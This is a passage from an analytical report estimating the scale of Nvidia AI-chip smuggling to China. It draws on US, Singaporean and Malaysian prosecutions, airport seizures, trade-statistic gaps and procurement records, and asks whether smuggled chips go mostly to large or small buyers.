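In the biggest case, federal prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to buy servers that were really for customers in China.

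According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme, so $510 million is a minimum. News reports often conflate the two figures, but the department does not state that every server in the $2.5 billion ended up in China.

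Converting these sums into chip counts is harder than in the Lui case because the chips were more varied. The indictment lists H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). At Lui's price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips. B200 servers cost more. If all the servers held B200s and cost an assumed $500,000 each, the same money would buy 1,020 servers, or about 8,200 chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal about 20,000 H100s.

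So the goods that allegedly went to China in those roughly three weeks came to between 8,000 and 15,000 chips, with the computing power of perhaps 14,000 to 20,000 H100s. A cluster of 2,048 H100s, as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, would cost about $72 million at Lui's price, and the alleged flow could have supplied one such cluster every three days. By the same conversion, the full $2.5 billion would be 40,000 to 71,000 chips, but that is an upper limit based on purchases.

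In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the servers that Company-1 claimed to be storing and recorded 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the machines the staff were shown were non-working replicas and that the real ones had already gone to China.

If each replica replaced an eight-chip server, the missing machines held 16,856 chips, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. They would have cost about $590 million at Lui's price, or just over $1 billion at $500,000 each. Both values exceed $510 million, which suggests the diversion went well beyond three weeks in the spring of 2025, but they fall far short of $2.5 billion. Company-1 may have claimed to keep other servers elsewhere, received more after the inspection, or bought some machines that were never part of the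 scheme.

In the autumn of 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea strengthens the case because a participant has admitted that the scheme existed. It does not settle the size of the shipments, since the newspaper does not report that he accepted a particular quantity. Of the other two defendants, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027, and Chang is still at large in Taiwan, according to prosecutors. Super Micro is not a defendant and maintains that the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

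### Shipment size against scheme total

The table compares the known lots with the totals. Chip counts assume eight chips per server, and counts derived from sums of money use the prices above. "Alleged" refers to the charges as filed. EconoTimes's December 1, 2026 review of five US cases mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one decision to exclude key evidence, but does not match each one to a case. Some allegations may therefore have gained or lost support since the charges were filed.

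| Case | Largest known lot | Scheme total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford | At least 200 A100s in one export | 400 A100s delivered; ten H100 machines and 50 H200s stopped | Alleged |
| Taiwan | 50 B300 servers by one route (400 chips) | 74 servers delivered (592 chips); 56 stopped | Alleged |
| Lui | One order of 27 H100 servers (216 chips) | Over $300 million (about 8,500 chips if all H100 servers) | Alleged |
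| Hao Global | Shipment sizes not stated | Over 7,000 chips ordered; at most about 2,600 bought | $160 million exported or attempted: admitted by Hsu |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | One order of 600 restricted servers (4,800 chips) | 1,100 restricted servers sought (8,800 chips); none delivered | Alleged |
| Super Micro | $510 million in about three weeks (8,000 to 15,000 chips); individual shipments not stated | At least that much; at most $2.5 billion (40,000 to 71,000 chips) | Sun admits the conspiracy; quantities alleged |

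In the Janford and Taiwanese cases, smuggled chips arrived in lots of a few hundred, and the totals were not much larger. Those two cases alone would suggest that the trade supplies small clusters. The lots in the Lui case were of similar size, but the total was about 40 times larger than the one order described. The Super Micro lots were not small unless the goods went out in a great many consignments. Even 50 equal consignments in three weeks would have held 160 to 290 chips each, and the customers in China would still have received thousands within a month.

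Small schemes are common, but when each scheme's lots are added up, the Super Micro scheme could account for more chips than all the others in the table combined, perhaps several times more. The typical case is therefore a poor guide to where a typical smuggled chip came from.

Prosecutions are not a random sample of smuggling, though. US investigators can most easily detect schemes that buy from American companies or use American banks. They may miss a small reseller, or a large buyer with a convincing front company abroad. It is hard to guess whether prosecuted cases skew toward large or small shipments, because big orders leave more evidence but may also involve people better placed to hide them.

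The cases also lag behind the trade. Most of the US charges concern conduct between 2023 and 2025, when companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could receive restricted chips without a US licence. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to those three countries, and to Indonesia and Brazil, would require a licence unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States. The rule may make it harder to place large orders through an intermediary like Company-1, which could push smugglers towards smaller lots or different countries.

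### Buyers and destinations

A scheme that shipped many chips would supply a large cluster only if one customer took most of them. The court papers seldom identify the customer, and a customer they do identify may not be the company that used the hardware.

In the Texas network, Fox describes the Hong Kong logistics company as "the ultimate customer for certain GPUs". He links it to a technology firm in Shenzhen that supplies AI equipment and helps other businesses with import and export declarations. Such a firm could well have resold the chips, in one lot or in many. The payments don't identify a single final user either. Hao Global received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China, including at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong company. Other funds came indirectly from companies in China, sometimes through front companies. KEDT reported that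 prosecutors declined to speculate on what the chips were being used for.

Zheng, Kelly and English apparently had several buyers in mind. According to the Justice Department, Kelly drafted a message to potential partners in March 2024 that mentioned "a few customers in China". If that was true, even an order for 600 servers might have been split among three or four moderate-sized clusters. The charges against Lui also refer to more than one buyer. The Associated Press's report on the Taiwanese charges does not name a recipient for the 74 servers.

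Prosecutors in the Super Micro case also mention customers without naming them. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* states that a company in Thailand received the servers and that they then went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies having received them. If Alibaba did receive most of the servers, its holding could have grown by thousands of chips in a few weeks. But the evidence for Alibaba's involvement comes from press reports, and even a confirmed sale would not show how many data centres the servers went to.

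None of the charges identifies a data centre in China or gives the number of chips installed in one. The best-supported deliveries therefore count as "shipped" on the five-step scale of evidence, and English's orders count only as "ordered".

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case may know more than they have published about where the servers went. They say the defendants and their brokers exchanged messages about how many servers to order and "the locations in China where those servers were to be shipped". Those messages could show whether thousands of servers went to a handful of addresses or to dozens. Sun's plea agreement also requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask.

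## What do the cases in Singapore and Malaysia show?

Several of the American cases involve goods sent through Singapore or Malaysia, including Lui's 27 servers, sent to Kuala Lumpur. Both countries have also opened investigations. Prosecutors in Singapore have filed one set of charges involving 917 servers, and Malaysian customs officers have seized 102 servers at an airport. Neither government has publicly traced any of those servers to a data centre in China.

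### Why the trade passes through these two countries

The value of Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore does not measure smuggling, because multinational companies often buy through a regional office and have the goods sent elsewhere. Customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. But goods that physically arrived in Singapore made up less than 1% of revenue, the minister Tan See Leng told Parliament in February 2025, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. When Nvidia began to classify sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, the United States, Taiwan and China made up 98% of the total, which left at most 2% for all other countries, including Singapore.

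But even 1% of Nvidia's roughly $130 billion in revenue that year would buy about 4,600 servers at the price in Lui's order. The percentage may also leave out chips that Nvidia sold to a server maker such as Dell, which then sold the finished machines in Singapore.

Malaysia has many real data centres, so large server orders are unremarkable. The government has approved 117 data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, and operators do not have to disclose their end users. Importing AI chips does not require a licence either. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister,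 Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Taiwan, where much of the world's AI hardware is assembled, exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that this category includes everything from cheap laptops to AI servers. Laptops alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but much of the hardware may simply have gone into Malaysian data centres.

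US licensing was no obstacle either until the rule changed in November 2026. Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

### What each country's law covers

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia enforces US export controls as such. Singapore says it does not enforce another country's unilateral controls but will prosecute fraud and other breaches of its own laws, according to Outlook India. The main charge in its chip cases is therefore fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The alleged victims are the companies that sold the servers. A buyer who dishonestly told Dell that it would use the servers itself could be guilty wherever they ended up, even if they never left Singapore.

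The Singaporean cases can reveal only a limited amount because prosecutors must show that a statement about the end user was false, but do not have to find the real end user or establish which chips were in the servers. If prosecutors do not mention China, that is weak evidence that the servers went somewhere else.

Malaysia regulates the movement of the chips more directly. Since July 2025, anyone who exports, re-exports, tranships or transits high-performance American AI chips from or through the country has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The trade ministry restated the rule in November 2026 and added that giving customs false information about such goods is also a serious offence, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Exporters who know or suspect that the chips may be used for restricted activities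 must also notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). These rules cover physical re-exports, which is hard to reconcile with The Rakyat Post's claim that the government admits to having no specific law against them. However, officials who don't know who imported the chips will struggle to notice when they leave.

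The rule is also recent. Before July 2025, sending restricted servers on from Malaysia to China could break US law without requiring this Malaysian permit. All the purchases in Singapore's largest case came before that date.

Johari plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many chips they import. The requirement would apply only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. It would give the government a count of chips at each site, which the smuggling cases lack, but only for sites in Malaysia.

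### The Aperia case

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. Police have investigated 22 people and companies since February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

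On February 27, 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei, chief executive of the technology company Aperia International; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, who allegedly controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life. The transactions in the case were worth about $390 million, according to *Fortune*. A week later, prosecutors brought a second fraud charge against Wei and Woon. The two charges concerned statements to Dell and to Super Micro, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. In April 2026, prosecutors also charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim.

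In July 2026, prosecutors also charged Luxuriate Your Life and three companies in the Aperia group: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Lim and Woon told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it bought and lease them to other companies.

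Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$42 million). Prosecutors allege that Wei used S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy it. His lawyers say he and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

The November 2026 charges are the first to give a detailed count of servers. They concern Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Prosecutors say the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi faces 41 charges, NJ Global 35 and Superphi six, apparently one for each transaction. Prosecutors allege that they had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Shi and both companies are due in court on January 4, 2027.

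### What 917 servers amount to

If each server held eight chips, the purchases work out as follows:

917 servers ÷ 41 purchases ≈ 22 servers per purchase

917 × 8 ≈ 7,300 chips in all

7,300 chips ÷ 41 purchases ≈ 180 chips per purchase

An average purchase was slightly smaller than Lui's order for 27 servers, and would fit easily in the smallest of the three cluster sizes. But the purchases came about once a week, and twelve would have supplied more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. The total is slightly more than Hao Global's original order.

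The price casts doubt on that total. The servers were worth more than $100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which cites the broadcaster CNA's report on the charge sheets. If they were worth exactly $100 million, the average would be about $109,000 per server, well under half of what Lui's customer paid for servers with H100s. At Lui's price, 917 servers would have cost $258 million, which it would be odd, though accurate, to describe as "more than $100 million".

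So the servers were probably a mixture, or held older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes all 917 servers as containing restricted Nvidia hardware. But Fakti reports that the authorities do not claim every server had Nvidia chips, which is more consistent with the low average price.

If the true total was close to $100 million, there are two simple ways to estimate the computing power. At Lui's price, the two companies could have bought at most about 355 servers with H100s, or 2,800 chips, even if the other machines had cost nothing. Alternatively, if all 917 servers held eight A100s each, the 7,300 chips would have about as much computing power as 2,300 H100s. Either way, the companies would have acquired roughly as much computing power as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. The figure would be lower if many of the servers held no AI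 chips.

Aperia and the others may also have handled more than the 917 servers, because the 2025 charges covered a larger sum, $390 million in transactions. Prosecutors have not published a server count for those transactions or said how much they overlap with the ones involving the 917 servers.

### Where the servers went

The servers have been traced only as far as Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, but that it was unclear whether Malaysia was the final destination. He was describing the whole case, months before prosecutors brought the charges over the 917 servers. More than a year and a half later, neither country's investigation had found that the hardware reached China, according to Tom's Hardware.

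Malaysian officials have made no more progress. In November 2026 Johari said he had yet to see documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips. His ministry was checking customs records for such exports, including any by Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of the cloud company Megaspeed.

One machine outside the Aperia case has a clearer trail. A GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte had shipped it there as a sample in late 2025 and followed it with smaller deliveries, according to The Rakyat Post. The company says it had the required export permits and a signed agreement against diversion, and has asked the customer for an explanation. The rack proves that hardware delivered to Malaysia can end up in a Chinese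 data centre, but it is little evidence of how much other hardware has.

### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

In the Malaysian seizures, officers could count the servers because they found them in one place. On June 5, 2026, they inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, which customs valued at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million. The goods had arrived by air and were due to leave for another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On October 15, officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, worth 49.5 million ringgit, or about $12 million.

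If each server held eight chips, the June servers would have held 576 chips and the October servers 240. The October servers were worth much more each, about $407,000 compared with $181,000, which suggests they held newer chips. Officials have not named the models. If the June servers held H100s and the October servers held B300s, each shipment would have had roughly the computing power of 600 H100s.

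Customs officials link both seizures to one syndicate. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that they attribute at least five attempts to it, with seizures totaling more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October goods alone come to 102.4 million, so either the other seizures were small or the total is well above 100 million. Officers had called in a Malaysian company that facilitated the October shipment, but had reported no arrests by October 28, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

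None of the seized servers reached a buyer, and officials have not disclosed who ordered them or which country they were bound for. One syndicate made five attempts, however, which suggests that it expected to make repeated deliveries.

### The gap in the trade statistics

Trade statistics can reveal smuggled goods that the authorities did not intercept. A sale between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics, and a large mismatch between them can be a sign of smuggling.

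In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI applied this test to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia, which is a weaker claim than saying that smuggling caused it.

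The gap is in the direction one would expect from smuggling. Someone who sends restricted servers to China has a reason to misdescribe them when they leave Malaysia, and customs officials say both airport shipments were misdescribed. The importer has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, because the restrictions are mainly American. Exporters had less to fear from Malaysian customs during the first year and a half of the period, when Malaysia had no permit rule, but an accurate export record could still have helped American investigators.

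The $3.2 billion difference would amount to about 91,000 chips if it were all H100 servers at Lui's price, or about 51,000 if it were all B200 servers at an assumed $500,000 each. The five airport seizures were worth roughly $25 million, less than 1% of the difference, although they happened in a later year.

Mirror statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not, but this adds only a few per cent and cannot explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Goods that leave one country in December and arrive in the next in January are counted in different years, but this effect should be small over two years.

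Indirect routes could matter much more. Customs services usually record an import under the country where the goods were made, and an export under the last destination the exporter knows of. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells ordinary office servers to a wholesaler in Hong Kong, who later sells them to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, so a gap appears even though everyone reported truthfully. The same convention also complicates the smuggling explanation, because a server built in Taiwan that only passes through Malaysia should count as Taiwanese when it reaches China, unless the importer declares otherwise.

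Free trade zones and product codes cause further differences. Goods that stop in a free zone on their way between two other countries may never appear in Malaysia's export figures. Two customs services may also classify the same shipment differently, one as complete computers and the other as parts. Even when they agree, the codes describe the type of machine but not the chips inside, so a server for hosting websites can have the same code as one with eight H100s. The value per machine would help separate them, because an AI server costs many times as much as an ordinary one.

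It is not known how much of the $3.2 billion gap these causes explain. The gap is large enough to make smuggling on a considerable scale plausible, and it is consistent with the seizures and the rack in Shanghai. But it is a national total for two years, and published trade totals don't include the buyers or their addresses. The lower estimate of 51,000 chips would be enough for 25 clusters the size of DeepSeek's, one very large campus, or 6,400 owners with a single server each.

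### Small lots and large buyers

Some shipments in the region were even smaller than Aperia's. The American research organisation C4ADS used public documents and trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that, by its analysis, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The average shipment was therefore worth about $268,000, close to the price of one server with H100s. C4ADS (2026) warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available records.

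The same seller may offer both small and large lots. In September 2026 the Chinese reseller Runli Tech advertised a single B300 server that it said was in Malaysia. Less than a month later it advertised 80, which would hold 640 chips, or about 1,600 H100-equivalents. The advertisements were aimed at Russian buyers, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. The research firm that found them could not confirm that any of the company's shipments contained restricted chips.

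The size of a batch may depend on what the seller had in stock, how much the buyer could pay that week or what the freight company could carry. Superphi and NJ Global could have sold each batch to a different customer or all of them to one, and the list of 41 purchases would look the same.

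## How many smuggled chips does a single buyer in China take?

Reported purchases range from four chips to 4,800. Most of the buyers researchers can name are universities, institutes and military units, which usually buy a server or less at a time. Brokers describe much larger sales to companies, and a handful of these involve far more chips than all the small purchases with published counts combined.

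### Universities, institutes and military units

Small public buyers are the best documented because Chinese public bodies publish their tenders and contract awards. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Those 56 chips would fill seven servers, and the buyers were spread over at least six cities. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had more than 30 times as many chips.

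C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same investigation, names some of the buyers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to run a communications-management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely, but had not yet chosen a supplier.

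Other searches of procurement records have found purchases of similar size. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Beihang University, which does aerospace and defence research, announced in March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) reports that an institute in Guangdong bought ten H100s in April 2024.

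The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has also advertised for small numbers of chips. Burgiss describes a January 2025 notice in which the military's logistics department sought one server with eight H100s and asked for "genuine licensed products". The PLA Air Force Medical University issued a tender for eight H200s to train a language model for medical research, according to a Reuters review carried by LexisNexis. These notices count only as "planned" on the five-step scale of evidence.

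Much of this hardware may not be smuggled. Chinese companies could once buy the A100 and A800 legally, so a university that buys one in 2026 may be getting old stock or a second-hand chip. H100s are better evidence of smuggling, because CNAS dates their launch to March 2023, after the controls had begun.

The largest collection of military records supports the same conclusion. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The A100 appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. The records do not show whether the chips reached the military, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia told the publication that the military's supposed reliance amounted to "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

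One contract in WireScreen's collection is much larger than the rest. The National University of Defense Technology awarded about $55 million for 474 servers, and unlike most orders, this one was explicitly for a single cluster. With eight chips per server, the cluster would have 3,792 chips, enough for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's. But the price works out to about $116,000 per server, less than half of what Greg Lui's customer paid for servers with H100s. The servers may have held older chips, fewer than eight chips each, or in some cases no AI chips at all.

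Most of these buyers probably keep their small lots in small clusters. A university department that buys four chips to manage a communications network has little reason to combine them with another university's, because its work doesn't require a larger cluster.

Some small users rent computing power instead of buying chips. WireScreen describes a military contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time from a Chinese commercial provider, which keeps the hardware in its own data centre. Burgiss found that Huazhong University of Science and Technology had rented H800s for 43 "unit months" over two years, or fewer than two units on average. A provider with many such customers needs a lot of chips, so demand from small users can concentrate chips among a few providers.

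### Orders of hundreds and thousands

Private companies don't have to publish tenders, so most of what is known about their orders comes from brokers, customs data, invoices and court papers. The smallest orders are about the same size as the universities'. Trade records from July and October 2024 show a Vietnamese company sending 8 and 16 A100s to Elb International, a Hong Kong firm, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025). These two shipments were among six of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total.

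*With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, an August 2024 *New York Times* investigation by Swanson and Fu, is the source for both the orders of 200 or 300 chips and the batch of about 2,000. A vendor in Shenzhen's electronics market described the smaller orders. A business owner said he had shipped the larger batch from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photos and a message in which he and his supplier arranged an April delivery for $103 million. This is good evidence that he made the deal, but it doesn't identify his customer or customers.

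The Hao Global case in Texas included an order somewhat larger than the Shenzhen vendor's. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. The Wire China reports that, according to court documents, the actual buyer was a single unnamed company in Shenzhen. Sixty full boards would hold 480 chips, at $22,500 each. That is close to the average price per chip in the case, so the boards were probably full. Epoch AI estimates from the plea deal that 1,776 of Hao Global's chips reached China, so this buyer would account for about a quarter of them.

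The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) has the clearest report of a large order for one buyer. An electrical-appliance company in eastern China placed a $120 million order for 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips. CNAS, which retells the case, says the servers went from Malaysia to the buyer. If the company put all the chips in one cluster and used them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its H800s, it could repeat V3's pre-training in about 46 days. The company may have wanted the servers for its own AI projects, or it may have planned to rent them out or resell them.

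Epoch AI lists an even larger deal, for 4,800 chips, by a broker identified only as Mike. This information apparently also comes from The Information's reporting. The hardware cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. As with the *New York Times* batch, it isn't publicly known whether one customer took all of it.

Company invoices provide better evidence for a purchase in 2025. That May and June, Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to its own subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. The figures come from Chinese tax records obtained by Bloomberg, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The exact chips are uncertain, but every possible configuration was under US export controls. At eight chips per server, the total would be 2,464 chips. Each server sold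 for about $299,000, close to Lui's price. It is also unclear where Sharetronic got the servers, and it may have bought them in several smaller purchases.

### What Chinese sellers had to offer

Online listings show how many chips sellers claim to have, which sets a rough limit on how many they could sell to one customer at once. CNAS searched Baidu Tieba, a forum that doubles as an informal market, and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. It found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, all of them on Baidu Tieba. Those selling servers claimed an average of about 1,200 chips, and those selling cards claimed about 400.

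CNAS says the listings imply a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It seems to have applied the two averages to every listing, including those that gave no figure:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

The total therefore depends on what may be a small group of sellers who chose to advertise a quantity. A few very large claims could also have raised the average well above what a typical seller had. Several brokers may have advertised the same chips, each hoping to obtain them once a customer paid.

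CNAS says that some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and that larger sales are probably missing because big customers can get lower prices and more reliable deliveries by negotiating directly with suppliers further up the chain. This makes the survey a poor guide to the largest buyers. CNAS treats the data mainly as evidence that a market exists.

The *Financial Times* investigation of July 2025 found much larger sellers. Distributors in three Chinese provinces sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in about three months, and the B200 was the most widely available. The investigation relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. The "racks" described in news reports were eight-chip servers, each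 about the size of a large suitcase. Each server sold for 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the normal price, according to DIGITIMES.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the chips prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, since the dates overlap and the newspaper's report repeatedly mentions Super Micro products. Adding the two totals could therefore count some chips twice.

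One distributor, Gate of the Era in Anhui province, accounted for nearly $400 million of the sales. At the reported prices that would buy:

$400 million ÷ $490,000 ≈ 820 servers, or 6,500 chips

$400 million ÷ $420,000 ≈ 950 servers, or 7,600 chips

If the chips were all B200s, they would equal about 16,000 to 19,000 H100s. The company, founded only that February, had obtained at least two bulk shipments of servers, according to Notebookcheck. A seller of that size could have supplied three customers with about 300 servers each, or more than thirty with 25 each.

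The reports contain hints of both small and large buyers. Local vendors advertised on social media and offered testing and after-sales support, which they probably wouldn't have needed to do if a few giant buyers were taking everything. But the distributors sold to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). These suppliers were also intermediaries, and they may have bought from several distributors to equip one large data centre, or divided one purchase among several clients.

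### The median order and the median chip

People disagree about whether buyers are small partly because they disagree about what to count. The table lists eleven reported purchases or deliveries with usable chip counts. It omits unfilled tenders and the 474-node cluster, whose chip count is too uncertain, and includes the Shenzhen vendor's typical sale as one order of 250 chips.

| Buyer or recipient | Chips | Source |
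|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 4 | C4ADS |
| Beihang University | 4 | Baptista |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 8 | Tom's Hardware |
| Guangdong research institute | 10 | Burgiss |
| Elb International (two shipments) | 24 | All Eyes on Wagner |
| Customer of a Shenzhen vendor | 250 | Swanson and Fu |
| Unnamed Shenzhen company | 480 | The Wire China |
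| Unidentified | 2,000 | Swanson and Fu |
| Electrical-appliance company | 2,400 | The Information |
| Sharetronic | 2,464 | Tom's Hardware |
| Unidentified | 4,800 | Epoch AI |

The median of the eleven orders is 250 chips, but the four largest orders hold 94% of the chips. If all 12,444 chips were ranked by the size of their order, the middle chip would be in Sharetronic's purchase of 2,464. A random sample of buyers would therefore consist mostly of small ones, even though most of the chips went to large ones.

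The table surely leaves out many small purchases, but this hardly affects the result when counting by chip rather than by order. If there were 500 more laboratories with one eight-chip server each, the median order would fall to eight chips, but the median chip would still be in the appliance company's order for 2,400.

Orders of a few hundred chips matter much more. Another 48 orders of 250 would be enough to move the median chip into an order of that size. That number is plausible, since the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Large orders are surely missing from the table too, and each order for 2,400 chips offsets about ten for 250. So most chips go to large buyers only if there is at least about one order for 2,400 chips for every ten for 250, and the public evidence is too thin to establish that ratio.

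The result also depends on who bought the 6,800 chips in the two deals with unidentified customers. If the brokers split them among companies that took 250 each, orders of 250 or fewer would account for 57% of the chips in the table. The evidence for large buyers would then come from the appliance company and Sharetronic, which took roughly 2,400 chips each.

Large buyers may be underrepresented, because journalists find vendors who advertise, and a company that arranges its own imports has no need to advertise. Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through market intermediaries, with a 90% range of 57% to 96%. The rest would go directly to end users, and a company is more likely to arrange its own imports for thousands of chips than for a few dozen.

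### From orders to holdings

A single order shows only the minimum number of chips a buyer owns. The Shenzhen vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips "at a time" but didn't say how often the same companies came back, so their total holdings could be small or large.

Repeat buying is easier to see at Tsinghua University in Beijing. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examined 54 procurement records spanning seven months and found that the university had awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and the RTX 5090, a powerful gaming card. If each record were for one eight-chip server, the purchases would total 432 chips. But a university's laboratories often buy their own equipment, so the chips could be in dozens of rooms. A company that rents out servers, like Sharetronic, has more reason to keep its machines together so it can offer customers large clusters.

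## Which sites in China are known to hold restricted chips, and how many?

Public evidence places restricted Nvidia chips at one large Chinese data centre, the Yangtze River Delta Project in Shanghai. Loan filings identify a little over 900 there by model. Other filings cover up to 4,096 chips that may or may not be restricted, most of them apparently at the same site. Larger numbers appear only in construction plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai, and in accounts of DeepSeek's hardware based on estimates or unnamed sources.

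### Loan filings from the Yangtze River Delta Project

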